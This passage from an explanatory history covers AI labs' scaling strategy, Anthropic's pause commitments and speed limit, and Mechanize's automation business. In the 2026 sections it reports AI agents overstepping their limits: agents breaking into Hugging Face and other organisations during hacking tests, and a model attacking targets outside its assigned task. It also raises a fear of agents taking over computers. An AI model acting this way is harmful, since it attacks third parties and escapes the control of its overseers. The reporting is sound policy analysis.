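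## Did more capable models alert policymakers, as some researchers hoped?

Some people defend building powerful models by arguing that governments needed to see one. They argue that officials rarely act on a danger they have only heard described, and that somebody will build powerful AI sooner or later. A careful laboratory should therefore build an impressive system early and show it to officials. Rivals will see it too, which will speed up AI development, but on this view the early warning gives officials more extra time to prepare than the speedup takes away.

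Suppose that officials would otherwise begin to act at time $A$, and that powerful AI would arrive at time $T$. If a demonstration makes officials act $w$ months sooner and makes powerful AI arrive $s$ months sooner, the time they have to prepare becomes

$$(T - s) - (A - w) = (T - A) + (w - s).$$

The demonstration gains time only if $w$ is greater than $s$. The officials must also use that time to make AI safer, but they might instead decide that their country should build it first.

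### Who made this argument, and when?

The full argument is easier to find in sources from after ChatGPT's release than in earlier ones. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman argued that OpenAI should release a series of increasingly powerful systems, partly to give policymakers time to understand them and write rules. Anthropic's co-founders were also speaking in retrospect when they said forecasts of AI progress would get people to take safety seriously.

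OpenAI's publications from 2018 and 2019 are evidence of a weaker aim, measuring progress so that officials and others could plan. Researchers can measure progress by studying existing systems, without building new ones. A memo proposing GPT-2 or GPT-3 as a warning may still turn up, since Dario Amodei's "The Big Blob of Compute" stayed private for years. Unless one does, warning policymakers looks like a reason for scaling that people gave afterwards.

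There is better evidence for the weaker aim. In Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), Danny Hernandez recalled that around 2016, when he was advising Open Philanthropy on forecasting, its head, Holden Karnofsky, told him that predicting AI progress was the most good a forecaster could do. Hernandez began working on this, and a few months later he and Amodei produced the chart he became known for.

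### "AI and Compute"

OpenAI published the chart in *AI and compute* on 16 May 2018, a month before GPT-1. *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's Law, would have given a sevenfold increase.

Amodei and Hernandez estimated the compute in two ways. Where a paper described a network in enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications needed for each training example. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of training, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network at the start of the chart, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. They aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, accurate enough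 to show a 300,000-fold rise.

*AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of OpenAI's post, gave governments only mild advice. Amodei and Hernandez called foresight "essential to responsible policymaking" and wanted work on safety and misuse to start at once. In a later addendum, OpenAI suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of it was becoming too expensive for universities. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues in 2020 that he didn't want private companies to own all the "particle accelerators".

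Amodei and Hernandez also thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop. It did slow down. The chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program from October 2017 that taught itself the board game Go. GPT-3 came 31 months later, and on the 2018 trend a record training run at that date would have used

$$2^{31/3.4} \approx 560$$

times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 used only about twice as much. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Over five years that is a 3,000-fold increase, whereas the tenfold yearly growth of the 2018 chart would give 100,000-fold. An official who had simply extended the line would have been right to expect rapid growth and badly wrong about how rapid.

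Hernandez later attributed a factor of about 37,000 in the growth between 2012 and 2018 to increased spending and a factor of about eight to cheaper computing. This breakdown is arguably more useful to a government than the chart itself, because it means the growth came almost entirely from spending decisions, which governments can influence.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page of plausible prose. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would hold back the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, and it published a small version instead. In May it decided to release larger versions one at a time, and gave selected researchers access to the two biggest.

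| Month in 2019 | Version released to everyone | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters, 8% of full size | OpenAI withheld the training code and data |
| May | 345 million, about a quarter | Partners began to study the larger versions |
| August | 774 million, about half | Five other groups had reproduced the full model, to OpenAI's knowledge |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | Other developers had released larger models since August |

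OpenAI knew from the start that others could copy GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did at first and to give AI researchers time to discuss what they should publish. But *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, reproduced GPT-2 as early as August. By the last stage, larger models were already public, and OpenAI continued the staged release mainly to give other developers a complete example of one.

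The partners studied how extremists might use GPT-2, how biased it was, and whether software could detect text it generated. Cornell University researchers found that more than 70% of readers thought text from GPT-2 was credible as a New York Times article, VentureBeat reported. But by August, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the released versions. The caution may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

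This was a sensible experiment in publishing, but it was less suited to warning governments. OpenAI addressed the announcement mainly to other researchers, and asked governments only to consider monitoring the spread of AI and measuring its abilities more systematically. It also described dangers that officials already knew about, such as disinformation and impersonation, so they had little reason to think a new kind of problem was coming.

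### "Predictability and Surprise"

Anthropic's researchers addressed policymakers more directly in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that scaling laws predict a model's average performance but not its particular abilities, so companies would keep paying for larger models without knowing what those models could do. Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish were among the co-authors.

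DeepMind's Gopher was one of their examples. On a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, hardly better than guessing, but the full model scored 60%.

To show how a harmful ability might go unnoticed, Ganguli and colleagues tested their own models on a task they thought no language model should do. They gave the models short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would commit another crime. Small models did poorly. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% for COMPAS, a risk score designed for the purpose. When the description mentioned race, the model was also more biased than COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted a new crime 2.21 times as often for Black people as for white people, while the ratio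 for COMPAS was 1.92.

Nobody had trained the model to do this, so the experiment is an example of a laboratory using a capable model to warn people. Ganguli and colleagues also wrote that many of the most surprising abilities appear only at large scale, so small models are a poor place to look for them. This was half of the case for building capable models in order to warn people, and they made it before ChatGPT.

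However, their model had less than a third as many parameters as GPT-3, which was almost two years old, and several companies had announced bigger ones. They could demonstrate the problem without building the most capable model, which suggests that a laboratory that wants to warn people needs a good model but doesn't obviously need the best one.

Their recommendations were more detailed than OpenAI's. They wanted governments to pay for computing that academics could use, and noted that a model like GPT-3 cost perhaps $1 million to $10 million to train, while the Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion to build. They also asked for public measurement of what deployed systems can do, and for independent auditors.

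### What governments did

Some American legislators paid attention after GPT-2. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, testified in June 2019 at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos and recordings. That December, Congress ordered an intelligence report on the subject. But legislators had worried about deepfakes before GPT-2, and neither step did much about language models.

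GPT-3 had even less visible effect. In January 2021 Congress created a task force to plan shared computing for AI researchers, but legislators had proposed it around the time GPT-3 came out, so the model can't have been the main reason. In April 2021, ten months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for models that could do many jobs.

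ChatGPT drew policymakers' attention within months. Italy's data-protection authority temporarily blocked the chatbot in March 2023, and Altman testified to the US Senate in May. In July, seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and China issued rules for generative AI. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November and set up an institute to test advanced models. The European Parliament amended the draft AI Act to add duties for makers of general-purpose models, and the act became law in 2024.

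GPT-4 and the well-known scientists who warned of extinction that spring also helped alert policymakers. But a chatbot that officials could try for themselves seems to have done more to alert them in a year than charts and papers had in the previous four years.

The earlier work may still have helped once officials were paying attention. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the AI Act assumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" above $10^{25}$, about 30 times as much as GPT-3 used. Amodei and Hernandez had helped make compute a familiar measure of AI progress. The British institute's job is also similar to the public measurement that Ganguli and colleagues had recommended. Officials in a hurry tend to use ideas that are already available, which is the best argument for the weaker aim.

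Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka each estimated how much closer ChatGPT brought powerful AI, which allows a rough test of the stronger claim. If officials would have reacted to GPT-4 just as quickly, ChatGPT made them act at most 15 weeks sooner, the time between the two releases. Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks would mean the world gained at most 11 to 14 weeks of preparation. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would mean, at best, somewhere between a gain of 7 weeks and a loss of 1.

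Without a free chatbot, GPT-4 might have taken longer to get officials' attention, which would make the gain larger. But the calculation also assumes that the gain lasted, and some of it was lost when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### Demonstrations and accidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The break-in happened during a test of the agents' hacking abilities, and OpenAI had not staged it to persuade anyone.

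Officials responded within two months, though it isn't always clear what prompted them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of the month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed a wider investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But Axios reported that the commission had started its investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

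On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents, along with regular talks. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Early in October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

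The breach was one of several alarms that autumn, including Amodei's call to slow development, so nobody can say how much of this the breach caused.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated computer network with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute published this result the day before the White House accord, too late to have influenced it much.

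A test like this gives officials better evidence than an accident does, because the testers know what they asked the model to do and can compare the model with others. But politicians find accidents harder to ignore, because accidents have victims. The Hugging Face breach also shows a risk missing from the argument for building capable models in order to warn people. OpenAI failed to contain the agents it was testing for a dangerous ability, and a laboratory that wanted to warn people would have to run the same kind of test.

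### Investors and rivals were watching too

Critics object that a demonstration also alerts people who want to build AI faster, and that they often react first.

| Demonstration | Investors and rivals | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July; Nvidia had trained a larger model by August | A hearing on deepfakes in June |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Many models of similar size, from about a year later | No rules for such models in the EU proposal of April 2021 |
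| ChatGPT, November 2022 | New Microsoft investment in January 2023; a Google chatbot announced in February | Voluntary commitments in July 2023; binding EU rules in 2024 |

An investor can act as soon as a few people agree, while a legislature has to win votes and write rules that will survive in court. So even when officials and investors see the same thing on the same day, the money usually moves first. (Legislators did hold a hearing on deepfakes before Microsoft's 2019 investment, but a hearing commits nobody to anything.)

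Some of the researchers saw that their work had this effect. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the head of a chip company could show investors the graph from "AI and Compute" as proof of demand. He found it much harder to say what the graph meant for the arrival of powerful AI. Ganguli and colleagues, several of whom had discovered scaling laws, wrote that these laws "de-risk" investment in large models. They added that companies gain prestige from such models and can use them to attract scarce researchers. OpenAI had used GPT-2 to recruit, ending its announcement of the model's dangers with an invitation to people "excited about working on cutting-edge language models" to apply for a job.

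Hernandez was more careful in the 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking. He said that he didn't like to talk about AI progress without also urging people to work on safety. Asked how developers might cope if they ran out of text to train on, he avoided speculating because a solution would be worth so much to anyone building models. But he still told a general audience that computing power would probably keep growing and algorithms would probably keep improving for 10 or 20 years, which an investor could use.

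Defenders reply that people ignore warnings without a working system. The years before ChatGPT support this view. Hernandez recalled that AI researchers used to laugh at anyone who gave human-level AI as a reason for their work. He compared this to the early weeks of COVID-19, when cases were already growing exponentially but most people paid no attention until it affected them. Officials had the 2018 chart, the GPT-2 announcement and the 2022 paper, but did very little until millions of people were using a chatbot.

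This reply is right about how officials behave, but it doesn't show that a safety-minded laboratory had to build the system. The defenders themselves say that somebody else would soon have built one, and officials would have noticed that one too.

A laboratory could also show a model to officials in private, which would reveal much less to its rivals. OpenAI gave a private demonstration in 2019, but to Bill Gates rather than to officials.

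## What did the GPT-3 researchers do after founding Anthropic?

Anthropic's founders wanted to study powerful models without setting the pace for other developers. Six years after they left OpenAI, their company sells some of the world's most capable models, and Dario Amodei is asking governments to slow the industry down.

### Leaving OpenAI

Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that seven people moved to Anthropic together at the beginning of 2021. They met in back gardens because of the pandemic. She said they wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI and safety. Dario Amodei, her brother, added that they wanted an organisation devoted entirely to that bet. Neither mentioned a quarrel with Sam Altman when giving these reasons.

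Karen Hao gives a harsher account, reporting that the Amodeis described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", and that Dario and others complained to individual board members. Dario first talked about leaving to Jared Kaplan, an old friend and former flatmate, and then to Daniela, Jack Clark and a few others. Hao accepts that they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but she thinks Dario also wanted more control over how AI developed. These two motives are hard to separate, because someone who thinks the wrong people control AI has a reason to want control himself.

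They were also in a hurry. One of those who left told Hao that scaling laws meant the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, so "we're on a clock". If they waited too long, they might never be able to afford to catch up. This suggests that they meant from the start to build models that could rival OpenAI's. The co-founders have said they studied scaling so that people would take AI's risks seriously, but they also used it to decide when to start a competitor.

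Dario Amodei, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Clark, five of the seven co-founders, had helped build GPT-3 and now had to compete with it. All except Clark had also worked on the scaling laws. The other two co-founders were Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability, and Daniela Amodei, who had managed OpenAI's safety and policy teams.

### Holding Claude back

In the same March 2022 interview, Dario Amodei said Anthropic needed large models for its safety research but "shouldn't be racing ahead". He said it should not build models much bigger than other labs' or stir up excitement about them, and that he wanted models "reasonably close to state of the art".

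A year later, in *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic said that it generally kept its capabilities research private "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The company had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers only when other companies' public models were nearly as capable.

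Anthropic had Claude about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT but held it back, giving up the chance to start the chatbot boom. This is good evidence that the founders meant what they said about the pace of AI development. But the decision was easier than it looks now, because the company had no customers to lose and nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be.

*Core views* also argued that a safety laboratory needed models near the frontier. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods worked only with large models, such as debate and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. Researchers also needed to see how safety methods changed as models grew. And if large models turned out to be very dangerous, proving it would require evidence from large models.

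Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but thought too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on outdated systems. It planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. It also said it might put its efforts into halting AI progress if alignment proved close to impossible.

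### Competing for the lead

A month after *Core views*, TechCrunch reported on a leaked pitch to investors. Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars within 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. It expected training to take about $10^{25}$ operations, four times as many as Google's PaLM. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, took about twice as many as Anthropic's planned model, so by compute alone Anthropic was planning to catch up with OpenAI.

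But Anthropic also argued in the pitch that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch. An investor who believed this would want Anthropic to be one of those companies. The argument is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark a year earlier about not racing ahead.

Anthropic did take the lead in some areas. In 2023 it offered a version of Claude that could read 100,000 tokens at once, about three times as many as OpenAI's best model. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many standard tests. That October it became the first large laboratory to let the public try a model that operates a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. By late September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models.

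*Core views* said that Anthropic aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities and that it had released Claude once the gap was small, but it did not promise that the company would stay behind. Many people who worried about AI had still expected Anthropic to follow the leaders and compete on reliability. They had some reason to, since a company that leads the field pushes its rivals to go faster even if it doesn't publish its methods. Hao concluded that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI in little more than style.

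### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made the public commitments it had planned, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and specified the safeguards each level required. If its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

Paul Christiano, then a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, wrote that the policy made a pause more likely and gave the company an urgent reason to finish its safeguards. He added that voluntary promises could not replace regulation, and that a worldwide, enforced pause would reduce the risk further. Oliver Habryka objected to the policy's name because he thought it implied that a laboratory should normally keep scaling and clearly could do so responsibly.

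In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safety. It also dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

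One defense of the change is that if Anthropic stopped while a less careful rival was a few weeks behind, the rival would take the lead and the world might be no safer. This was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on. Under the new rule, Anthropic can be cautious only if it is well ahead, which gives it a safety reason to go faster. Amodei had used almost the same argument at OpenAI to make GPT-3 as large as possible.

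### The race to the top

More broadly, Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it makes other companies behave better. He calls this a "race to the top", and in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* he describes three ways it could work. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices. And by publishing detailed accounts of the risks, Anthropic can help the public oversee the industry.

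Amodei wrote that when someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he wrote, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

He also admitted that the main difficulty is that a leading company has more influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy despite the company's mistakes, and that it has several times given up revenue or much of its lead. The best recent example is Mythos, a powerful model that he says Anthropic held back from February to June 2026.

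Some evidence suggests that competitors copy Anthropic. OpenAI published a policy similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy three months after it came out, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked the leading companies for such policies before its safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic was not the only influence.

A clearer case came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. OpenAI had its own reason to reassure people, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, but it was plainly copying Amodei's specific idea.

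Companies also follow each other in loosening safety commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic revised its promise to pause so that it depended on the company's lead over competitors. Nobody can show that OpenAI's decision caused Anthropic's, but both companies were reacting to the same competition.

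The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic encourages other companies to improve their safety practices but also to build superintelligent AI sooner. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even the best current practices are far from adequate. He also noted that Amodei admits a company can influence the others without being first, though it would have less influence.

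This last point is the hardest for Anthropic to answer. Its evidence shows that a respected company can spread good practices, but not how much of that influence it would lose if its models were six months behind. Many of the candidates in Amodei's story might still have come to Anthropic in that case.

### The turn towards slowing down

In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

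On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building better AI (recursive self-improvement), and progress had sped up sharply. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which had shown him how a group of agents could act together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over computers across the internet.

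He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work. They would check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Bank supervisors already work inside some banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to uncontrolled progress. They would need their governments' help, because some kinds of coordination could raise legal problems.
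3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and find ways to check that everyone complied.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that a slowdown would not end America's lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Fist and Khan reported in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. Fist and Khan favoured preparing ways to slow down in case the danger proved real, and choosing policies that would do little harm if it didn't.

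Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when many people called for one, because models were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that researchers could learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two would now be worth having.

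This is a reasonable argument about when to slow down, but it weakens an earlier one. In 2022 he told the Future of Life Institute that researchers could use the models of the day to study future dangers, which was a large part of his case for building them. If researchers could learn so little about alignment from those models, Anthropic's early safety research was less of a reason to stay near the frontier. A defender could reply that weak models had to be built before useful ones, but that does not explain why it had to happen quickly.

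### Proposed laws and a speed limit

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the second part of the essay, in which he outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises the principles. The table compares them with what Anthropic had done by early December.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic had done |
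|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally | Published risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models | Agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | Begun working with evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors | Adopted a wait of 14 days |
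| Pacing the frontier | Safety thresholds to meet before going further | Delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models |

He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness even if they had obeyed the new law.

The speed limit is the most unusual proposal. During the wait, a company could not use its new model for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic's version exempts alignment, security and safety work, so for two weeks only that research benefits from the new model.

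A rough calculation shows how much this would slow a company down. Suppose that researchers work at speed $v_0$ with the old model and $v_1$ with the new one. If they have to wait $w$ days, they lose $w(v_1 - v_0)$ of work, and making it up at the new speed takes

$$w\left(1 - \frac{v_0}{v_1}\right) \text{ days.}$$

| Wait | Delay if the new model makes research 20% faster | Delay if it doubles the speed | Most generations of models in a year |
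|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 4 |

The last column assumes companies could train each model instantly, so the true numbers would be lower. Usefully, the limit slows research most when each new model brings a large improvement. But two weeks is very short. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Even if a single new model doubled the speed again, Anthropic would lose only a week. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor at once.

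Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model from November to January to improve its alignment work and its protection against theft of the model, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. It moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to safety projects, as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

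### Can Anthropic afford to slow down?

A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, pointed out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see it start. Anthropic had also mentioned the delay in October in its share sale prospectus, which listed the cost of safety measures as a risk to investors. The company continued to release models, with Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more ten days before the shares began trading.

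The prospectus is still evidence that the delay was real. A false statement in it could bring legal trouble, as Tech Trenches accepted, and Anthropic had little reason to invent a delay that might deter investors. The new products also don't contradict Amodei's proposal, since he never asked companies to stop releasing models, but they show that the slowdown had not yet hurt the company much.

Evaluators with enough access could check the dates and whether staff obey the 14-day rule. However, Mowshowitz wrote that the laboratories had not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. Without that access, the public has to take Anthropic's word for much of this.

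Anthropic's business also depends on releasing new models often. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of the company's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers. Anthropic could withstand a six-week delay, but a year's delay would leave it with old products while it still owed those payments.

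Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would do nothing to slow down alone except admit evaluators, and that it expected to lose to competitors unless AI took over more of the work of building AI. A month later the company went slightly further by adopting the 14-day wait, but its plan for making money still relies on the process that Amodei wants the law to restrain. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, business professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capabilities could outpace safety.

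Some critics want much more than a slowdown. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to the November essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks even a pause is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed people could do so safely. Mowshowitz replied that Amodei had not explained why he believed this, or why he expected to realise in time if he was wrong.

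## Why did some people funded for AI safety turn to speeding AI up?

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate all work. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a forecasting institute that depended heavily on AI safety funding. They thought other people exaggerated the danger of AI, and they wanted its benefits as soon as possible. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, say they build powerful AI because it is dangerous and careful people should be among those building it.

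### Epoch and its funders

Besiroglu, Jaime Sevilla and several others founded Epoch in 2022 to gather data on AI and forecast its progress. Epoch's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It gave Epoch about $2 million in 2022 and $6.9 million in 2023 through its programme on the risks of advanced AI. It wanted better forecasts of when such AI might arrive. But the grants were for general support, so Epoch could choose its own research, and its staff did not have to believe that a catastrophe was likely.

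Epoch also described itself in neutral terms. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, quotes its stated aim to "scrutinize the driving forces behind AI" and forecast their effects on the economy and society. But in early 2023 Epoch asked for donations on a forum popular with people who give to AI safety, and it was still recruiting there in December 2024. Some donors could reasonably have assumed that Epoch shared their worries.

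Sevilla, Epoch's director, has said he helped start the organisation to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he grew more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. Just after Mechanize's launch, he wrote that "on net I support faster development of AI". He was speaking for himself, and said his staff held a range of views.

### What Mechanize builds

In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they would build simulated workplaces in which AI systems could learn jobs by reinforcement learning. To train a model to repair an online shop's software, for example, an engineer copies the code, gives the model a description of the fault and a programmer's usual tools, and writes tests that only a correct repair will pass. The model attempts the repair many times, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

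The founders thought developers needed vastly more of these tasks. In another essay from 2025, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, they estimated that DeepSeek had trained R1 on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, a person would need

$$600{,}000 \times 5 \text{ minutes} \approx 5.7 \text{ years}$$

of continuous work to solve them. By comparison, they thought people would need tens of thousands of years to write the text used to train GPT-3. They proposed giving models about 10,000 years' worth of tasks, in the hope that models would then pick up new jobs as easily as GPT-3 had picked up new language tasks. They were trying to repeat Dario Amodei's jump in scale at a later stage of training.

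The method suits programming because a computer can check the result. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’* quotes Kevin Roose doubting that it would work for jobs where success is harder to measure. Training AI for such jobs, which include teaching and management, would bring back the problem that led researchers to use human feedback.

Mechanize's backers included the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. Daniel Gross, who had co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever, also backed it. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mechanize was already working with Anthropic, so its first customers apparently included a laboratory that presents itself as cautious.

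By 2026 Mechanize was focusing on software engineering. It had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026). In August, Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology without buying the company, an arrangement that can avoid scrutiny from competition authorities. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) put the deal at more than $1.5 billion, or about $43 million per employee. That price comes from reports of the negotiations, and the final terms may differ. Google had completed the hiring by 12 September, and Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had joined Google DeepMind in August, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

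### The case for faster growth

Barnett and colleagues noted that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They expected complete automation to bring explosive growth, and with it much higher living standards. A standard formula for a country's output shows why:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

$Y$ is output, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $L$ is labour, and $A$ is the level of technology. If $\alpha$ is about 0.35, doubling capital raises output by only 27%, because the number of workers stays the same. But if AI could do all the work, companies could build labour as they build machines. Doubling capital and labour together would double output, which would pay for more of both. Some of the new AI workers could also do research that raises $A$.

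In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed this argument and nine objections to it, including regulation and shortages of other inputs. They found explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. Less than two years later, as founders, they called explosive growth "likely" if AI automated all labour.

Besiroglu also told TechCrunch that wages would rise, because people would be more valuable in jobs that AI can't do. This conflicts with the company's aim, since full automation would leave no such jobs. He added that people have other income, such as rent, dividends and welfare payments. But many people own very little, and one critic of the launch pointed out that people whose labour loses its value also lose much of their bargaining power, since those who own the machines have less reason to trade with them.

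### Their doubts about catastrophe

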